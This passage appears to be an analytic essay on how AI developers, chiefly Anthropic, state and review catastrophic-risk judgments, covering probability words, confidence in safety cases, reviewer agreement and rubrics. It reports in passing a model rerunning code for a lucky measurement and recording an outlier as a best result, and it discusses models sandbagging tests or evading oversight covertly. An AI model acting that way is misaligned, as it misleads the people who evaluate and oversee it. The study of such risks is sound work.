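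However, a qualitative judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had replaced the survey as the main evidence. The officer had talked to employees and observed their work, and concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task precise enough to serve as a formal test.

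Anthropic published three examples of failures to give readers some idea of the basis. In one, a user caught four separate factual errors in a tutorial, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model reran the same code many times, hoping for a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as a new best. These failures are real and rather damning, but Anthropic picked them from internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails or whether a new graduate would fail less often. A random sample of 100 tasks, graded by people who didn't know whether a model or a junior researcher had done the work, would have been better evidence.

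Anthropic held its conclusion about Mythos Preview "with less confidence than for any prior model" but did not give a figure. A fall from 99% to 97% might not affect the decision, whereas a fall from 95% to 80% probably should.

Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risks remained low. A comparison like this is much easier to check than an opinion about replacing researchers, but it carries forward any mistake in the earlier judgment.

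By August Anthropic had a better measure, a test called CoBench, which is described in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) on the company's August report. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, leaving out tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is a judgment, but because the company has committed to it, readers can see that Model 2 fell about 22 points short.

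In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the three-outcome criterion proposed earlier, METR's answer would be "not ruled out".

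### What people mean by "unlikely"

"Low", "plausible" and "less confidence" describe a probability without giving a number, so readers can take them to mean different odds. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote national intelligence estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds this meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, was startled.

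Kent then asked the colleagues who had debated and signed the sentence what odds of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20. Nobody had noticed that some of them expected an attack and others did not.

Kent proposed giving each phrase a range. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probably not" about 30%, give or take 10. Many colleagues resisted, but American intelligence agencies eventually adopted something similar. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts which words to use for which probabilities:

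| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. "An attack is unlikely" is a judgment about the attack, while "we have low confidence in this judgment" is about the quality of the evidence. The directive bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

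A published table of probability words helps writers more than readers. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which people read sentences from an IPCC report and stated the probabilities they thought the writers intended. Their answers were less extreme than the scale prescribes and varied widely between readers. Readers departed from the scale even when they had it in front of them. Their interpretations also varied with their existing views about climate change.

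Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same drift towards 50% among members of the public in 24 countries, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. Printing the range beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to what the IPCC meant. An AI developer could easily do the same. A safety committee has more expertise than these readers, but so did Kent's colleagues.

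Rounding numerical forecasts to probability words can lose real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events, rounded them to match the probability words that analysts use, including the directive's, and checked both versions against what happened. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This is evidence against the objection that experts can't distinguish 20% from 30%, so a word would be more honest. However, these forecasters were predicting events that happened or failed to happen by a set date, so they could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

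### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against what people intend) have much the same problem as Kent's phrase. The first came in October 2025 from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and the latest from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August:

| Date | Rating of overall risk |
|---|---|
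| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had increased but kept the same label. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it changed the label in August. Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating of "very low", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

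An outsider can't tell whether either decision was right without knowing where "very low" risk ends. The August report defines terms such as "misalignment", "pervasive" and "severe". Mowshowitz, who goes through the definitions one by one, calls the final rating "kind of vibey" and doesn't think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk.

The older documents don't settle it either. In February, Anthropic rated three of its four catastrophic risks "very low", some with a qualification, and the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. It then summarised all four as "low". In that summary, "low" includes "very low", so the August change could mean almost nothing. Similarly, when the pilot report called the risk of sabotage very low but not fully negligible, METR agreed that it "is low". It is unclear whether METR was endorsing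 Anthropic's rating or proposing a slightly higher one.

An undefined scale also makes contradictions hard to detect. Anthropic divides the total risk into parts and rates one of them, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that this makes the total at least "low", since a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. If so, the arguments could not have supported "very low", whatever the results of the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could reply that "low" means something different for a part than for the total, and no outsider could show otherwise. Mowshowitz would lean towards calling the overall risk "medium", but without definitions nobody can tell how much the two disagree.

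According to Mowshowitz, the August report also changes Anthropic's February rating of one risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers can't tell whether it had discovered new facts about February or had begun to use the terms differently.

Outside review has added little so far on this point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it made no redactions. Reviewers with more access could test more of the facts, but they still couldn't test an undefined boundary.

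Anthropic couldn't simply borrow the intelligence agencies' table. There, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and the company surely doesn't mean that its models have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The lowest range is 1–5%, so the table has no words for a chance of 1 in 10,000. For an extreme harm, this is the same defect as the survey's "<50%" option. A scale for catastrophes has to make its distinctions at the bottom, perhaps like this:

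| Rating | Chance of the named catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| Very low | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| High | Above 1 in 100 |

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and two honest experts could easily give ratings two rows apart. The ranges would still let reviewers check whether the ratings are consistent with each other. If engineered misalignment is "low" on this scale, the total is at least 1 in 10,000, so rating the total "very low" is wrong. A developer could also attach a consequence to each row before anybody knows the rating.

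Defined ranges would have helped Anthropic to explain its August decision as well, which may have been perfectly sensible. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and think that the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is "low", although the argument supports "very low". Almost all of the risk comes from the 5% doubt about the argument, and new incidents can increase this doubt without changing any step in the reasoning. For this reason, reviewers of extreme risks need to state their confidence in the argument as well as the probability it arrives at.

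### 95% confidence in a seven-part argument

The 95% in that calculation is harder to reach than it looks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small part of a safety case for the claim that deploying a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They found that a reviewer must be about 99.3% confident in each of this part's seven components to be 95% confident that all of them hold.

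They used two methods, both of which are simple enough to reproduce. In the product method, the reviewer multiplies the confidence in each part. If it is c for all seven, then

c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.

In the "sum of doubts" method, the reviewer adds up the doubts instead. The doubt about each part is 1 − c, and the total may not exceed 5%:

7 × (1 − c) = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

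Both round to 99.3%. Less confident reviewers soon run into trouble:

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Whole argument, by product | Whole argument, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

A full safety case has many more than seven parts. With 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very challenging, particularly where a part depends on a prediction. The staff who judged Opus 4.6 could not express more than 50% confidence that it fell short of the threshold. If Anthropic had used their answer as one of the seven parts, the whole argument could not have reached 95%, however strong the other six were.

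The product method assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in another more likely. This is rarely true of AI tests. If a model deliberately underperforms, several tests fail together. If all seven parts depend on a single assumption that is 95% likely to be true, and have no other weaknesses, the whole argument is also 95% likely to hold, not 70% as the product method gives. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence. It gives the worst case, in which the flaws never overlap, so the true figure can be higher but not lower.

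Dependence has the opposite effect when several arguments support the same claim and only one has to be right. Barrett and colleagues mention this structure as a possible way to reach high confidence without being nearly certain of every part. For example, Anthropic's August report calls severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four lines of evidence, two of which make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

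Whether four modest arguments can add up to a strong one depends on how separate they are. Suppose that, starting from even odds, each "unlikely" argument by itself would lower the chance to 30%, and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 40%. If the four are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds:

3/7 × 3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/49,

which is a chance of about 7.5%. "Very unlikely" would then be fair, at least by the intelligence agencies' table. If all four rest on the same assumption, the chance may stay close to 30%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Reviewers should therefore put most of their effort into that assumption.

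A final figure of 70% confidence in a safety argument doesn't mean a 30% chance of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare the final percentage to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes how far to trust the forecast, not how sunny the day will be. A safety claim can also be true even though the argument for it fails, as METR concluded about Opus 4.6.

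The forecaster's 95% comes from a long record of sunny and rainy days, whereas AI developers have written only a handful of safety cases and seldom learn whether one was right. The figures for the individual parts of a safety case therefore have to come from judgment. To make these judgments easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. They used language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun such a panel and examine its reasoning, which they can't do with a committee's private discussion. But the panel may consistently give the same wrong answer, especially if its members are similar models with similar training.

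Developers can also make a more modest claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support with 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest a claim of the form "the probability of harm above a stated cost is no more than Z%", which an argument may support with more confidence. The committee would still have to decide whether Z is acceptable, but it would have a specific number to debate.

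### Do confidence calculations work?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by NASA safety researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. The methods' inventors had rarely tested them in controlled experiments or against historical cases, and had usually presented one worked example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before being used to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

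A formula for combining confidence figures could mislead. Suppose an argument has to show that ten hazards are under control. The evidence is excellent for nine of them, at 99% each, but there is none for the tenth, which gets 0%. Averaging the ten figures gives 89%, which looks respectable, while multiplying them gives zero. A developer that could choose its formula after seeing the evidence would be strongly tempted to average.

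The arithmetic in Barrett and colleagues is less open to this criticism than most, because both of their methods follow from ordinary probability theory, but the inputs are still open to it. The 99.3% for a particular part is someone's opinion, and people who say they are 99% sure are often wrong much more than 1% of the time. The calculation also treats any part missing from the argument as certain to hold. If reviewers are 95% confident that all seven parts hold, but nobody has thought of an eighth that has only an 80% chance of holding, the true figure is 76%.

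Barrett and colleagues largely accept that credible figures are very difficult to obtain. They still recommend the exercise, because people who have to give a number for each part discover which parts they doubt and can work on those first. This seems right even if the total is inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway's challenge also applies to verbal judgments. No controlled experiment has shown that a committee does better when it reads a safety case and calls it "convincing", and a verbal judgment includes no calculation that a critic could fault.

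A committee can therefore use these figures more safely to reject an argument than to accept one. A product of 96% offers little reassurance, because the inputs may be too high or a part may be missing. But suppose the committee's policy requires 95% confidence, and its own members are 90% confident in each of seven parts. Their confidence in the whole argument is then 30% if the flaws never overlap, and only 90% if they overlap completely. Both figures are below 95%, so the committee can't sign, and an outsider could point this out without knowing anything about the model.

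## Scoring rubrics and agreement between reviewers

If one committee member is 90% confident in part of a safety case and another is 60% confident, they may agree about the evidence but disagree about how good it has to be. The committee can settle that standard before anyone sees the evidence by using a rubric, which is a set of graded descriptions of the evidence that fits each rating.

### The parts of a rubric

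A full rubric splits a judgment into separate dimensions, describes every level of each one, gives example cases for comparison, and includes a rule for combining the ratings.

Medical researchers have one of the most elaborate rubrics. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, developed a tool for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its result. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes the current version. The tool covers five dimensions: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the results to report. For each dimension, reviewers answer several narrow "signalling questions", such as whether the order of allocation was random. An algorithm then converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".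 Broadly, the overall rating matches the worst rating on any dimension.

Rating each dimension separately helps prevent a strength in one from hiding a weakness in another. A reviewer who only has to say whether an AI model's tests were good may be impressed by 2,000 questions and overlook that the model had only one attempt at each. For the same reason, if a conclusion depends on every dimension, reviewers should use the lowest rating, not the average.

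RoB 2 is a useful comparison for AI safety because its users judge the quality of evidence and can rarely check their ratings against a right answer, though they can check whether other reviewers agree.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers independently rate the same 100 files:

| | Second reviewer: adequate | Second reviewer: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: adequate | 90 | 4 |
| First reviewer: inadequate | 4 | 2 |

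The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 files, about three more than expected by chance. Each rates 94 files adequate, so if they assigned their ratings at random, both would say "adequate" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the files and "inadequate" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, for a total agreement of 88.72%.

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers reach the same rating, corrected for chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

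κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Researchers conventionally call values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial". If the reviewers had still disagreed on eight files but had agreed that 46 were "adequate" and 46 were "inadequate", kappa would have been 0.84.

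When failures are rare, a reviewer can get high raw agreement without doing the work. Someone who approved all 100 files without opening them would agree with the first reviewer 94% of the time, more often than the conscientious second reviewer did, but would have a kappa of zero.

The files that matter most are the ones a reviewer considered inadequate. The first reviewer rejected six, and the second approved four of those, so whether a bad file gets through depends largely on who reads it.

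Kappa has problems of its own when nearly every case falls into one category. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a Dutch hospital's review committee reassess patients' records. In 22 cases the committee found the same harmful event both times. It thought the event might have contributed to the patient's death in 21 cases the first time and all 22 the second. Agreement was 95%, but there were too few cases in the other category for a usable kappa. (The formula gives exactly zero.)

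One alternative, the prevalence-adjusted kappa, equals twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two categories. It is 0.84 for the two reviewers above but higher, 0.88, for the idle reviewer, so it is a poor choice for a committee worried about rare failures. The simplest solution is to publish all four counts from the two-by-two table.

None of these statistics measures correctness. If both reviewers think one attempt per question is enough, they can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because when two reviewers answer differently on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. In the example, if all ten files that either reviewer rejected were inadequate, each reviewer missed four of them.

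### How often experts agree

Expert users of Cochrane's detailed tool often disagree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently judge one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Agreement on the overall rating was only 0.16, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was highest on randomisation, at 0.45, and lowest on departures from the intended treatment, at 0.04 for one version of that question. The raters had trouble with new terminology, the phrasing of the signalling questions and the subject matter of trials outside their own fields.

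Doctors have the same difficulty when they judge other doctors' work. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) examined 3,400 deaths in English hospitals. The 67 experienced doctors who reviewed the deaths had a day of training, written guidance, a structured form and access to a more experienced reviewer. They judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable. In 486 cases that two doctors reviewed, kappa was 0.45. Avoidable deaths were so rare that a doctor who never found one would have agreed with a typical colleague about 96% of the time.

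Experience may not improve agreement between reviewers much. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases with an overall kappa of 0.28. Neither their years of experience nor their previous work as peer reviewers was significantly associated with their ratings.

Narrow factual questions usually produce more agreement than broad judgments. In the Dutch study, the committee reached a kappa of 0.64 on whether a harmful event had occurred but only 0.32 on whether anyone could have prevented it. Klein and colleagues blame the lower agreement on the lack of a clear definition of "preventable". *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared two teams' ratings of 109 physical therapy trials using Cochrane's original tool and found the same pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response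 Clinical Questions* (2026), in which physicians graded AI models' medical answers, also found this pattern.

| What the experts reviewed | Narrower question | Agreement | Broader question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials, with RoB 2 | Was the randomisation sound? | 0.45 | How high is the overall risk of bias? | 0.16 |
| Trials, with the original tool | Was the allocation sequence random? | 0.62 | How high is the overall risk of bias? | 0.02 |
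| Hospital records | Did a harmful event occur? | 0.64 | Was it preventable? | 0.32 |
| AI medical answers | Is the answer correct? | 0.60 | How difficult is the question? | 0.21 |

(The last row uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.)

In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers agreed more about patients' outcomes than about the process of care, and no process measure had a reliability above 0.40. This is a particular problem for AI safety committees, which mostly judge processes, such as how well the testers worked, because the outcome they fear has not happened.

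Reviewer agreement is also mixed in rubric-graded AI evaluations. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts score 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. The experts put only 37% of the skills in the same category, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and once by more than 50. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of examples for calibrating their scores beforehand. In the German study, the physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the AI answers, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was widest for two models that rarely answered correctly.

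Averages like these can make a rubric look more reliable than it is if most of the cases are easy. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians grading a large set of medical conversations with AI agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared 82,500 rubric decisions by two groups of physicians, found that the hard cases often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. A safety committee is most likely to need a rubric for a borderline model, so developers should report agreement on borderline files separately.

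### Raising agreement

Reviewers agree more when somebody adapts a general rubric to the material. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) tested this during a Cochrane review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. Four raters first tried RoB 2 on five trials, and their overall agreement was −0.15, worse than chance. The team then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and treatment. Agreement rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven. The practice round and writing the instructions took about 40 hours, but the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

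This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled experiment. The later trials may have been easier, and the raters had more practice by then. Even after all that work, their agreement of 0.42 was only about as good as the doctors' agreement on avoidable deaths.

Describing the levels also seems to help AI graders. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had language models grade how serious it would be to leave particular facts out of a clinical note: critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 with a written rubric, while two generations of one family reached only 0.18 without described levels. Of the 52 cases that one generation graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical", so they were applying different standards rather than erring at random. The two comparisons used different pairs of models, so the rubric may not explain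 the whole difference. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the paper, also checked 32 of the rubric grades. They gave the same grade in 25 cases and were never more than one level away.

Rubrics written for one case can be more reliable than universal scales. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used both to rank doctors and two AI systems in simulated consultations. Two patient actors each completed the same ten scenarios, and the rankings from the case-specific rubrics held moderately to very well between actors. Universal ratings of how clearly someone explained things or addressed the patient's concerns were much less reliable.

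Reviewers also need complete files. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Fixing these problems might help only a little, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But a developer can easily state how many attempts the model had and which version the testers used.

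Adding reviewers is more expensive. If one reviewer's rating has reliability r, and reviewers make independent mistakes, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.45, the figure from Hogan and colleagues, two reviewers together reach 0.62 and five reach 0.80. Hogan and colleagues likewise say that high reliability would need at least five reviewers per record, which they could not afford. As with Anthropic's staff survey, adding reviewers can't remove a mistake they all share.

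Discussion can make reviewers agree more with each other without bringing them much closer to other reviewers. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of physicians discussed records and then rated them again. Physicians in the same pair agreed much more after the discussion, but agreement between physicians from different pairs barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.40, because each pair had settled on its own standard. In the physical therapy study, Cochrane's authors and the outside reviewers had a kappa of 0.02 on the overall rating, practically no better than chance. Members of a safety committee may likewise always agree only because they have worked together for a long time. Developers should therefore record each member's rating before the meeting and sometimes send the same file to reviewers from another organisation.

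### Formulas and professional judgment

Once reviewers have rated each dimension, either a formula or a person can turn the ratings into a conclusion. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical prediction, which combines information by a fixed rule, was on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' judgment. The two did about equally well in many of the studies, and clinicians were clearly better in only a few.

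Research on violence has produced the closest equivalent to a safety rubric. Mental health professionals use the HCR-20 to assess whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent. They rate 20 risk factors, including past violence, and then choose an overall rating of low, moderate or high risk. They may take other facts into account and don't have to add up the scores. This approach is called structured professional judgment.

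Structure seems to help. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies covering 45,673 risk judgments. Total scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgments did.

It is less clear whether the professional's final rating predicts better than the total score. Chevalier (2017), in *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores*, compared the two in 69 samples covering 10,871 people. The comparison used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The final ratings had an AUC of 0.701 and the totals 0.698, and the difference was statistically significant in only eight samples. Individual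 studies of the HCR-20 vary more. One that Chevalier cites found 0.86 for the final rating and 0.59 for the total, while another found 0.77 for both.

Although the two measures nearly tied, the professionals' final rating still added information to the total when Chevalier put both into the same model. A person's rating can therefore capture something that the items missed, even if it is no more accurate by itself. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* also reports that formula-based and judgment-based tools did not differ significantly in accuracy.

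According to *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, 92% of 191 studies of the tool's second version relied on summed item scores, which is not how practitioners use it. To avoid a similar mismatch, if the committee's final rating determines whether a model is released, AI developers should measure agreement on that rating and not only on the separate dimensions.

### Box-ticking and overrides

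Critics worry that reviewers will fill in rubrics without thinking. A reviewer might confirm that testers used "several attempts" without asking whether several was enough, or ignore a serious problem because the rubric has no dimension for it. Developers may also learn to produce whatever paperwork earns the top rating.

Reviewers using RoB 2, a tool for assessing risk of bias in randomized trials, can complete every box and still answer the wrong question. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* (Moore, Higgins and Dwan, 2023), which draws on 19 months of editing for Cochrane, reports that people often used the tool in ways its developers had not intended, despite detailed guidance and webinars. For example, reviewers rated a whole study when they should have rated one numerical result.

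One option is to let reviewers override the rubric if they record why. This preserves professional judgment, but the evidence from criminal justice is discouraging. Some risk assessment tools calculate an offender's risk level and let the assessor change it. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight such tools. Among offenders whose level an assessor had changed, the changes made the predictions less accurate, lowering the AUC from 0.674 to 0.593.

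Part of this drop could be misleading, because if an assessor raises somebody's risk level, the authorities may supervise that person more closely and prevent the offence that would have proved the assessor right. Still, it would be rash to assume a safety committee's overrides will be better.

Chevalier's results are more favourable to judgment, perhaps because the professionals in those studies gave everyone a final rating rather than intervening only in selected cases. The tools and the people assessed also differed between the two reviews, so their results aren't directly comparable.

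Banning overrides would be worse for AI safety than for criminal justice, because new models can have abilities that a fixed rubric omits. A better solution is to let any reviewer lower a safety rating by giving a reason, but to require agreement from a second reviewer who has no stake in the release before raising one. The file should keep the original rating, the new one, the reason for the change and the names of the people who agreed to it.

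Outsiders could then count the overrides. People who assess offenders mostly use overrides to raise the risk level, but a developer's staff have an incentive to lower it. If nine out of ten overrides at a company made a release easier, its board would have good reason to ask why, even if each written explanation sounded sensible.

### Fewer cases and less feedback

Researchers studying violence could follow thousands of people and see who reoffended, and the designers of the tools chose items with a known link to later violence. AI developers have few sign-offs and little feedback on them, so they can't estimate how much weight to give elicitation compared with, say, the range of threats the tests covered. The evidence that formulas are superior therefore applies only weakly to AI developers. A fixed rule would make a committee more consistent, but it could also lead the committee to repeat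 the same mistake.

The evidence on agreement carries over better, since people who judge trials and medical records also work without a known right answer. It suggests that developers should expect a new rubric to perform badly at first. If experienced raters reached an agreement of 0.16 with a tool as detailed as RoB 2, a committee using a page of new criteria for the first time is unlikely to do much better.

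Agreement is also hard to measure with few cases. In the Dutch study, the kappa of 0.32 for preventability came from 23 events, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.65. A developer with ten releases would learn even less. It could add cases by asking reviewers to rate old files or by creating practice files with known flaws. The practice files would test correctness as well as agreement.

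New kinds of evidence are a further problem. The instructions for the cannabis review covered one disease and one group of treatments, and clinical trials change slowly. Instructions for testing a chatbot may be of little use for testing a team of AI agents that works for a week. Developers will probably have to rewrite parts of the rubric and repeat the practice round whenever the evidence changes that much. Forty hours is a modest amount of time to spend on a decision about a dangerous model, but the delay could be unwelcome close to a release.

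### One dimension, with three levels

Elicitation is a good dimension to start with, because every negative test result depends on it. To keep the questions narrow, reviewers answer yes or no to these six:

1. Did the testers use the version that the developer plans to release?
2. Did they remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous questions?
3. Did the model have at least ten attempts at each task?
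4. Did it have the tools that a skilled user could give it?
5. Did a separate team then spend 100 hours trying to improve the score, and gain no more than 2 percentage points?
6. Did somebody read 50 randomly chosen failures and find none caused by faulty tools, refusals or signs of deliberate underperformance?

| Level | Rule | Example | What the committee may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "No" to any of questions 1–4 | The model had one attempt at each question, and testers counted refusals as wrong answers. | It may not use a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. |
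| Partial | "Yes" to questions 1–4, but "no" to 5 or 6 | A separate team raised the score from 52% to 60% and was still making progress when its time ran out. | It may use the score only with a safety margin chosen before the tests. |
| Strong | "Yes" to all six | A separate team raised the score from 60% to 61%, and the failures it read were real mistakes about laboratory work. | It may use the score without an extra margin for poor elicitation. |

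If the committee clears models only below 70% and uses a 15-point margin for partial elicitation, the model in the second example doesn't pass, because 60 + 15 = 75. The model in the third example scores slightly higher but passes this part of the review.

Reviewers will probably disagree most about question 4, since "skilled user" can be interpreted in different ways. The developer should collect examples of tools that count and tools that don't, and add to them after each disagreement. The numbers in questions 3, 5 and 6 are also debatable.

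Suppose a model earns a "strong" rating, but a reviewer notices that the testers never let several copies of it work together, which many users would do. None of the six questions covers this. The reviewer lowers the rating to "partial" and records the reason, and the developer adds a seventh question before the next model's review.

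## Required counter-arguments

The reviewer noticed that testers never let several copies of a model work together. This was a real gap, but the reviewer found it only by luck, because no question in the rubric required anyone to look for gaps. A developer can ensure that someone looks by requiring a person to argue, before the sign-off, that the safety statement is false.

This gives the reviewer an expectation that the two safety statements lack. The reviewer assumes a statement is false and writes down what the evidence would look like in that case. The evidence supports the statement only to the extent that it would have looked different under that assumption.

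Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests then find nothing. If the model lacked the ability, they would find nothing 90% of the time. A reviewer arguing the opposite case points out that the model had only one attempt at each question, so the tests might also find nothing 60% of the time if the model did have the ability. After the tests, the chance that it has the ability is

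(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

That is still above the 9% limit calculated earlier for clearing a model. If the testers allowed 50 attempts, they might miss a model with the ability only 10% of the time, and the same clean result would lower the chance to about 3%. The 60% and the 10% are guesses, but a committee that considers only why the statement might be true has no reason to estimate them.

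Organisations may require reviewers to argue against their own view, assign a colleague to play the critic, seek objections from someone who really disagrees, or have staff list specific doubts and resolve them one at a time.

### Arguing against one's own view

People tend to judge evidence more favorably when it supports what they already believe. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two ways of correcting this in two experiments with 150 participants. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence about a social issue, and the other examined how they test their impression of somebody's personality. Some participants received instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others received either explicit instructions to consider the opposite possibility or materials that made it easier to notice. In both experiments, considering the opposite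 reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

A developer that tells its committee to be objective is therefore probably using the weaker method, because the members already think they are being objective and the instruction gives them nothing specific to do.

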